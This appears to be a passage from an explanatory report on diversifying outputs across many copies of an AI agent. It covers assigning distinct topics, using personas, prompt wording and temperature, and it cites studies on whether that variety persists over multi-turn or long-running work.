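Unlike the players in these games, operators can tell their agents apart, so they can give each one a different task. Suppose ten agents each have to pick one of 100 topics. If each draws at random from the same list, there is a 37% chance that at least two pick the same topic. If the operator's software assigns the topics without repeats, no two agents get the same one. The software can also give each of ten agents a different part of a program to search for bugs.

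The model can generate the list. *PopGen* found it useful to generate more candidates than needed and then merge and filter them. With this procedure, the stronger model improved both quality and diversity.

Assigning agents different topics doesn't change how they treat those topics, so the operator may also want to give them personas with concrete rules of behavior and word each agent's prompt differently. Adding a second model can also help, but a new random seed only samples again from the same probabilities. Agents whose outputs have to match, for instance when they name shared files, should keep the same instructions and a low temperature.

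None of these methods makes the agents better informed. A persona or a higher temperature can make copies disagree about a fact that the model gets wrong, but their votes are still not independent evidence. The methods mostly bring out answers that already have some probability under the model, so pretraining limits the range of answers the copies can give.

It is also unclear how long the variety lasts. The studies by Ballestero and colleagues and by Schaeffer and colleagues used single requests with no memory, and the concert was one short session. Working agents accumulate notes and read each other's posts. *PopGen* found that in conversations of several turns, later answers stuck to earlier themes, which improved quality but reduced diversity. Zhang and colleagues got some of their most varied results from a version with several turns, but that version explicitly required the model to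 produce more answers each time. On Moltbook, agents' writing moved away from their public descriptions within a week.

None of these studies shows that a method keeps copies different over weeks of work. An operator could draw a new topic or wording at the start of every cycle instead of only once, but that is untested too. The operator could ask all the agents the same questions on the first day and again each week to see whether their agreement rate rises toward that of unmodified copies.
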